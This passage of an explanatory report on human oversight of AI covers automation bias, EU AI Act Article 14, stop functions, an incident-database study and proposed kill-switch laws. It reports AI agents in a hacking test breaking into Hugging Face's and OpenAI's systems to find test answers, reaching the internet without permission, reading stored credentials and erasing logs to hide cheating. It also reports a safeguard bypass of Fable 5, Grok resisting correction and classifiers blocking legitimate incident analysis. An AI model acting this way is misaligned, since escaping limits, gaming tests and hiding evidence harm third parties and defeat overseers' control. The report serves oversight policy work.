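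Adding reviewers does not always help. Pooling several people's labels generally reduced both misses and false alarms, but not when targets were so rare that most individuals missed them. If three reviewers each miss 60 per cent of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65 per cent.

Rare errors also make it hard to judge how good an overseer is. An overseer who catches 60 per cent of errors on average will catch four or more out of five about a third of the time, and two or fewer almost as often. Someone testing her at the second company would have to wait for 10,000 assessments to see her handle 50 errors, or else plant errors, which would make the test unlike the job.

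### How readily people accept a wrong output

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that overseers catch. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is reasonable to attend to other things when the system is nearly always right. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Improving a system may therefore make its overseer worse at catching the remaining errors.

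An experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 shows how large the effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
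|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an employer would have learned little about whom to choose as an overseer from a test with only correct suggestions. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The figures may not apply to hospitals, where users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

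More recent experiments have had similar results. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as well with omissions as with factual mistakes. This is roughly half the hit rate of the recruiter in the example. With a hit rate of 30 per cent and an unchanged false-alarm rate, she would find 15 of the 50 errors at the supermarket chain, and the cost would rise from 295 to 445, close to the 500 with no overseer.

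Professional training seems to give some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in which radiology residents at two levels of training assessed written breast-imaging cases. More training was associated with lower odds of this bias (odds ratio 0.09). If half of the junior residents' decisions were biased, this ratio would imply about 8 per cent for the senior ones. But the study had only 20 residents and used text without images, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

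A trial in working clinics found no sign of the problem. Some physicians received material from a chatbot before a consultation, and the researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell their notes from those of physicians without it. The classifier did little better than chance, with a score of 0.57 (*P* = 0.81). *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* treats this as compelling evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The finding suggests that results from simulations may not hold in clinics, where doctors can question the patient themselves. But the notes would probably also be similar if the chatbot was usually right, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how many of its errors the physicians would have caught.

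The variation may be partly due to how easily a person can check an output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. The buyer who oversees the purchasing agent can check a juice order against last week's sales in seconds, but a recruiter who doubts a score has to read the whole application and perhaps meet the applicant.

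### Policies that depend on an overseer

Governments have often required human oversight without first finding out whether people can do it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Others, such as Canada's directive on automated decision-making, stress the discretion of the official who receives the output, or call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

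Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. They create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm because an official was supposed to be checking.

He proposes replacing this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

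Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed. They cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. This objection does not defeat Green's proposal, which only requires an agency to show that overseers succeed in the case at hand. A harder problem is that their success depends on the error rate, which the agency may not know until it has used the system for some time. It could run a pilot in which officials decide every case without seeing the output, then compare the results.

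The habit Green criticised in his survey five years ago has persisted. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default answer in current American policy on government AI, including the White House's national framework and new state legislation.

### Can a law require awareness?

The AI Act goes further than most such policies by naming automation bias as a weakness it wants overseers to resist. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, although overseers are prone to others, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a program less than a person even when the program is more accurate.

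Awareness is a state of mind, but that alone doesn't make the duty unenforceable, because courts establish other states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. However, Article 14 only requires providers to *enable* awareness, so a provider could argue that putting the warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a measure whose effect nobody has checked cannot meet that standard. Their reading fits the law's purpose better, but the narrower one fits the word "enabled" at least as well, and a company facing a large fine will surely argue for it.

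The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list the factors that psychologists associate with the bias. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, accountability and much of the working environment. The overseer's own tiredness and conscientiousness also matter. Article 26, which sets the deployer's duties, does not mention the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have a duty to address the causes they control because Articles 14 and 26 belong together.

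Proving a breach would be difficult. A court case usually concerns only one or a few decisions, and one missed error is almost no evidence of inattention. Even the recruiter with a hit rate of 60 per cent misses two errors in five, and a perfectly alert person might miss the same ones. Re-creating her working conditions in an experiment would be too expensive in most cases. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told overseers about the bias and look for signs of inattention in the timestamps of their decisions. Event logs could therefore serve as legal evidence as well as technical records.

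Sometimes nobody can say which outputs were wrong. Suppose the provider of the CV screener treats a result as fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the screener selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's measure, though it would have passed with one more woman. The recruiter may look at the applications and decide the selection was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's measure does not bind her anyway. She has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. If she accepts the screener's selection, a court would have to decide what the right selection was before it could tell whether she over-relied on the screener.

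Measures against automation bias can also go too far. A provider that worries about fines has a reason to design its interface so that overseers reject the system's output too often, since Article 14 mentions only the opposite mistake of relying on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think the legislature may have accepted this to keep decisions in human hands. But the deployer pays for the extra mistakes, and the people affected may be harmed by them. In the second company above, false alarms already make up most of the cost.

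The exemption from the high-risk class also leaves a gap. It can cover a system that is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. The provider judges before sale whether its system meets this condition. The person may still change their mind after seeing the output, but the awareness duty will not apply.

Complying with Article 14 also does not settle how data protection law treats the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a decision formally made by a person rested decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

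### What interfaces, training and job design can achieve

Standards can address the human side of oversight by setting requirements for interfaces, training content and shift length. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies would have to keep up with it, perhaps through a checklist verified by psychologists. How much such requirements would help depends on how well the required measures work.

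The best recent evidence for an interface measure comes from a randomised trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians who had completed AI training worked on six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from the ratings of three different language models.

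Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Half of the recommendations were sound, so distrusting all of them would have been a poor way to raise the score.

A provider can build such a traffic light, and a tester can check that it appears and shows the right colour for a given rating. It is less certain that the light improves oversight, because the interval runs from a negligible benefit to a large one, and errors occurred in half of all cases, far more than an overseer would normally meet. If the three models share a blind spot with the system they rate, the light will be green for the errors that most need attention, and a physician who has learned to trust it might look even less closely.

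Explanations have a weaker record than their place in Article 14 might suggest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation may help a recruiter see why a score is wrong, but it may also make the wrong score more persuasive.

The overseer can also form her own view before she sees the system's output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide partly counteracts their tendency to follow the system, though users like such systems less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports higher accuracy from combining independently formed human and AI judgements than from showing people the AI's advice. Software can enforce the order by hiding each score until the recruiter has entered her own. But at three minutes each, 400 applications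 would take her 20 hours, and the chain bought the screener to avoid that work.

Sending the overseer only the doubtful cases may be more practical. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

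Such a filter could make the overseer in the second company worthwhile. Suppose it sends her 100 of the 1,000 assessments, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. At her usual rates she finds 2.4 errors on average and rejects about 10 sound assessments, so the cost falls to about 36, compared with 50 for no overseer and 120 when she reviewed everything. However, nobody reviews the fifth wrong assessment. A provider can build the filter, but its value depends on how many errors it catches among the deployer's own applicants.

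Sterz and colleagues consider 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and training is the only one they link to all four conditions. Showing people examples of the system's errors can help them spot such errors later. But the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the traffic light improved physicians' scores even though they had already had AI training. A standard that prescribed a particular course would still need evidence that the course works.

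Job design has the least evidence behind it, although long, monotonous shifts obviously threaten self-control. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers.

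Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing interfaces, but did not measure whether such interfaces help people find more errors. A standard could reasonably recommend the considerations, since bored and frustrated overseers are unlikely to stay alert, but it could not yet treat following them as proof of effective oversight.

Gaube and colleagues add a slower layer of oversight for faults that no single output reveals, such as the CV screener's slightly lower rankings for women. Specialists examine results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. This layer doesn't help the applicants in the first few weeks, but it reduces the demands on a recruiter who sees one ranking at a time.

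A standard could also require providers that test an interface with users to publish the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the share of outputs that were wrong, and who the users were. A deployer could then repeat the calculation with its own error rate and costs. To estimate that error rate, it would have to pay somebody to re-examine a random sample of the outputs, including those its overseers accepted.

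## Deciding when to stop: authority, evidence and the record of incidents

A stop function that passes every test still does nothing until a person or a rule triggers it. The rules require airline pilots to break off a landing and go around if the aircraft is not properly lined up and under control on its final approach. Pilots have the means to do so, yet Perez cites a 2017 project for the Flight Safety Foundation which found that they went around on only about 3 per cent of such approaches.

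People can also stop a machine too readily. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when clothing caught in an escalator. London's railway byelaws address the same worry by setting a fine for anyone who stops an escalator when there is no emergency. The buttons worked in both cities, and the dispute was about who should press them and when.

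### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a power to stop a dangerous system needs answers to four questions:

1. What can people stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
3. What evidence justifies a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute one?

Engineers can settle much of the first question, but the other three are matters of law and organisation. The answers vary considerably between technologies. The table summarises Perez's comparison.

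| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a stop reaches | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order | One train, with effects on others | One part of the system at a time |
| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers act on it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure company, each for its own part |
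| What evidence justifies it | A danger that anyone can see | Thresholds set in advance | Signals laid down for each role | Largely whatever the company concerned finds sufficient |
| Whose knowledge counts | Anybody's | Experts' and officials' | Passengers' and railway staff's | Split between developer, deployer and user |

The person who sees a danger is not always the person who may act on it. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to qualified operators. Another employee who notices the danger has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, and to give that operator the authority to order one.

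The supermarket chain with the faulty juice orders needs a similar route. Shop staff may be the first to notice the fault, when they find twelve times too much juice in the stockroom. If only head office can stop the agent and nobody there takes calls from shops about it, the staff have no way to get it stopped.

In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. He proposes that equipment controlled by an agent have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. Such a control suits dangers that a bystander can see, but it would not help with the juice orders, which look like any other payments until somebody compares them with last week's.

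Proposals for AI "kill switches" tend to leave unclear who would trigger the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified, according to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026).

### June 2026: a stop on disputed evidence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, and only a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence received Mythos 5. On 12 June, a US order barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using them. The company could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

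The letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A later account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

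Anthropic did not deny the bypass but argued that it was too minor to justify a stop, since several less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, saying that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases.

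The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and almost all the public evidence comes from its own tests. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific finding of its own. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the stop was needless or whether officials knew something they did not publish.

The legal authority was also poorly suited to the purpose, because export controls are designed to restrict foreigners' access to a technology, not to halt an unsafe one. The order ended up stopping American users as well, because the only control available could not block foreigners alone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute, with transparent rules and a basis in technical facts. By contrast, the US aviation regulator already had the power to ground aircraft when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in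 2019, a case Perez also describes. It acted on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes.

On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested both the old and new safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* likewise reports that the Commerce Secretary rescinded the controls after the company added safeguards.

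The evidence for restarting was thus much easier to specify than the evidence for stopping. By late June everyone knew which technique the classifier had to block, and testers could count how often it did. On 12 June the question was how dangerous the technique was, and the industry had no agreed scale for that. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four points:

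- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. But the published outline includes no score at which a government should order a stop, and no procedure for cases where a company and a government score the same bypass differently. A common scale would at least let them see which of the four points they disagreed about.

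### July 2026: a stop without a known source

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's solutions. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the attack.

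The owner of a computer system may shut out any intruder, and proof of unauthorised access is enough evidence to do so. Hugging Face had this authority only over its own systems, and the agents were still running at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

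Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and in August it published a technical report with a detailed chronology. The table shows what its staff saw and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing went on |
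| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A software service used by the agents had failed and showed signs of a takeover | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
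| 19–20 July | A new alarm led to credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Two weeks before the intrusion, the on-call staff had the means to stop the test, the authority to recommend a stop and an alarm that they had traced to the right agents, but they judged a stop unnecessary. That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce some activity that looks like an attack even when the test is working as planned. OpenAI concedes, however, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

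One team had also seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of its existence and significance. An outside regulator with the power to order a stop would not have known either unless someone had told it.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. The most severe alarms page them at any hour, and if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, a page on 27 June should have led to a pause, because the staff had found that the alarm was real. The decision at the time depended instead on whether the activity was serious enough to stop.

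The company also plans to define who may pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate already knowing what the monitoring had to find.

### Checking who gives the command

Software can answer part of the second question by checking that a stop command comes from someone entitled to give it. Perez distinguishes authentication, which establishes who sent the command, from authorisation, which establishes whether that person may order this particular stop. The agent that obeyed a stranger who was using someone else's display name did neither check properly.

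For the purchasing agent, the gateway could handle a command in five steps:

1. The sender's device writes a command that names the agent, the action and the time, and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. The gateway checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has forged or altered the command.
3. The gateway looks up whether the sender may order that action on that agent.
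4. It rejects commands that are out of date or that it has already carried out, so that nobody can record a genuine command and send it again later.
5. It carries out the command and logs it.

A provider can build all of this, and a tester can check it by sending a forged command, an altered one, an old one, and a genuine one from someone without the right permission. None of them should have any effect. The same checks matter even more for restart commands, because a forged restart would undo a genuine stop.

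Like the gateway itself, these checks have to be out of the agent's reach. In the July incident, according to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If the keys for stop and restart commands were kept in a store like that, an agent could sign a command to restart itself.

The deployer decides who may give which commands. If the chain authorizes only two people, both may be on a plane when the juice orders start, but authorizing 200 gives a thief 200 keys to try to steal. A valid signature from the purchasing manager proves only that the manager sent the command, which may still be a mistake.

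### Triggers that need no person

Some harm develops too fast for any overseer to react. In those cases, a system can stop itself when a measurement crosses a limit. Chemical plants routinely use such automatic shutdowns. Perez notes that protective software on some aircraft can take control from the crew to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

The gateway might, for example, halt the purchasing agent whenever the orders placed in ten minutes total more than four times the usual value, or whenever it cannot calculate the usual value. A tester can test the limit, and can also cut off the sales data to check that the agent halts.

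The measurement should come from a source the agent cannot alter. OpenAI found that models in its test sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated to get an answer. It is therefore safer to base the purchasing agent's trigger on the bank's payment records than on the agent's own log.

Gradual harm is harder to catch. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task in reasonable steps, none of which justifies a stop. A monitor can look at the whole sequence instead. In one study he cites, such a monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. However, the researchers had to define violations beforehand, and the detection rate does not measure how often a monitor would halt an agent that was behaving well.

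A deadline can combine a rule with a person's judgement. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. Staff who respond in time can still use their judgement. The deadline has to be short enough to prevent the harm. The purchasing agent can pay for all 400 shops' orders in 20 minutes, so giving the buyer 30 minutes to investigate would be too slow. For an agent that fast, the gateway should pause first and then ask the buyer.

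### Needless stops and missed ones

Like the recruiter who reviews the CV screener's output, a trigger can raise false alarms and miss real faults. Suppose a stop costs *N* if it turns out to be needless and prevents harm worth *M* if the fault is real. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, that is, when *p* > *N*/(*N* + *M*).

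Stopping an AI system requires less evidence when a needless stop costs less. If a needless halt of the purchasing agent costs €2,000 in delayed orders and a missed fault costs €50,000, the chain should stop the agent whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 4 per cent. If a short pause would prevent the same harm and a needless pause costs only €200, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent.

The same reasoning helps set an automatic trigger. In this illustration, the agent develops 20 real faults over ten years, and the chain compares three limits on the value of orders in any ten minutes.

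| Limit, compared with usual orders | Needless stops | Missed faults | Total cost at €2,000 per needless stop | Total cost at €200 per needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 300 | 0 | €600,000 | €60,000 |
| 4 times | 50 | 2 | €200,000 | €110,000 |
| 10 times | 5 | 10 | €510,000 | €501,000 |

The middle limit is best for the halt, which is slow to undo, but the strictest limit is best for the pause, which is quick to undo, even though nearly all the stops it triggers are needless. An engineer who makes a stop quicker to undo therefore lets the chain catch more faults without improving the detector. However, the strict limit interrupts work 30 times a year, which will tempt somebody to switch the trigger off, and the table doesn't include that drawback.

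Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it set Fable 5's classifiers. It deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier that ended the June dispute in effect widened it again, because it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The people harmed by a needless block are often not the ones who decided how cautious the system should be. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July intrusion. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the attack commands in the logs looked the same whether an attacker or an investigator submitted them. The staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have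 such a model ready before an incident, but does not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards.

A chain that handles thousands of orders a week can estimate the figures in the table from experience. Nobody could have done so for Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, when even the size of *M* was in dispute. Waiting for better figures also has risks. Perez points out that a more capable system may be better at avoiding detection, so a lack of recorded incidents might mean only that people have stopped noticing them. For rare and severe harm, people can use the formula to find where they disagree, but somebody still has to judge the probabilities.

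### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 from the same summaries and reports. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether something could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had mostly fixed in advance, and decided some hard cases himself.

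He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it produced racist posts |
| An order by a regulator or government | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
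| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| A cut-off by a platform or infrastructure company | 34 | – |
| A built-in technical stop acting in real time | 32 | – |

Built-in technical stops, which most closely resemble the stop function in Article 14, account for 13 per cent of the stops and fewer than 3 per cent of all the incidents. These figures probably understate their value. The database includes near harms, but a stop that works before anyone is hurt is less likely to make the news, so many successful stops will be missing from it.

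The line between a stop and a response after the event is also less clear than the figures suggest. In 2016 a security robot knocked into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Yet it counts Uber's decision to suspend its driverless tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

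Perez examined what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. A stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, like the pilots who continue a bad approach. The other 632 had no usable stop. In 506 of these, a stop was technically available, but there was no legal authority to permit or compel it. The remaining 126 lacked the technology.

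Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It influenced bail and sentencing decisions in the United States for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. But courts heard challenges to COMPAS and could arguably have halted its use, in which case a stop was available and nobody used it. The two models' labels differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents, with one label being "available but unused" and the other "possible but absent". When no other rule settled a case, Perez chose "available but unused", which worked against his own argument.

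The balance between law and technology changes with the kind of system and the kind of harm:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By autonomy** | | |
| Systems that do not act as agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 5 | 30 |
| **By harm** | | |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
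| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For agents and for physical harm, the record suggests that the first step is to build a stop that works. A regulator who relied on the overall total would miss this and conclude that the main need is for clearer powers to stop AI systems.

The reliability of the overall total of 506 legal cases depends largely on how the study classifies deepfakes. Its rules count harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the main things victims lack are a duty on platforms to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Perez acknowledges that reliably screening such content before publication isn't technically feasible either, so a reader could call many of these gaps technical. This rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, which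 is an extreme assumption, legal gaps would fall from 80 to 41 per cent of the total, and the main finding would reverse.

Agreement between the models was moderate at best. Before Perez resolved their differences, the models agreed in 80 per cent of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are 0.46 and 0.32. There is no such figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. Two models can also make the same mistake. When Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, he changed five.

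The models agreed even less on how autonomous a system was, so the ratio of 5 to 30 for agents needs particular care. Perez decided the disputed cases himself, and the comparison covers only 35 incidents. The 30 incidents with missing technology involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system, so most resemble the warehouse robot more than the purchasing agent. Agents were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for other systems, but Perez cannot tell whether this is because agents are more dangerous or because people are warier of them.

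AI systems readily resist being stopped in some experiments, but such resistance rarely appears in the record of incidents. Perez found two cases in 1,213. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The count uses a snapshot of the record from May 2026, so it doesn't include OpenAI's agents breaking out of their test two months later.

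## How laws word the duty to be able to stop an AI system

Most of the systems in Perez's incident record that had no usable stop lacked the legal authority for one, and lawmakers in several countries have begun to provide that authority. An engineer building a stop function to comply with such a law needs to know what must stop, how fast, on whose command, what state it must end up in, and how someone will test the function. None of the laws and bills below specifies all five.

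### Article 14 as a specification

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the system to halt in a safe state when the overseer commands it. The article does not define a safe state, set a time limit or prescribe a test.

The provider must also document the stop. As Perez explains, Annex IV requires the provider to assess the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation before sale, and Article 13 requires it to describe them in the instructions for use. The only technical measures these provisions name are those that help people interpret the output, so a provider could apparently complete both documents without stating how far its robot travels after someone presses the stop button.

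An engineer can still build to Article 14 if another document supplies the details it leaves out. Machinery standards supply many of these details for the warehouse robot. The provider of a CV screener has to wait for the European standard on oversight, or choose its own figures and defend them to an inspector.

### California's "full shutdown"

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before they began training one of the largest models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

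The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. This definition specifies what must stop more exactly than Article 14 does. An engineer can list the training runs, servers and modified versions of the model, trigger the shutdown, and check that each has stopped. Requiring the ability to shut down before training starts also makes sense, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

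The duty covers only what the developer controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot halt and the duty does not cover. A full shutdown would also leave the conventional parts of an agent running, such as a scheduled script that reorders fresh food.

The bill's nearest equivalent to a safe state was a requirement that the developer, when carrying out a full shutdown, take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The concern is sound, since a water company might use the model to schedule its pumps. But the developer may not know about that use, especially if the water company bought its software from someone else.

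The caveat is also in tension with the word "promptly", because SB 1047 required developers to weigh the consequences of a stop at the moment of shutdown, whereas makers of machinery have to do so at the design stage. A developer could have done most of this weighing earlier, for instance by listing its critical customers and agreeing with each how the customer would manage without the model.

A later California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's duties as subject to third-party auditing. An auditor would have had to decide what counted as "promptly", which might reasonably differ between a chatbot and a model that helps run a water supply.

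### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. Perez lists four things that developers would have to be able to do:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs;
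- end access to the system;
- suspend an identified pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill also provides for preserving the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how it ran. Investigators would need both of these to find out what went wrong.

Four capabilities are more useful than a single full shutdown because the developer can choose the least disruptive one that works. Anthropic lacked a narrower option in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from everyone. However, a developer can suspend a pattern of use only after someone has identified it and found a way to detect it. A successful test on ten sample patterns therefore wouldn't show that the developer could suspend one nobody has described yet.

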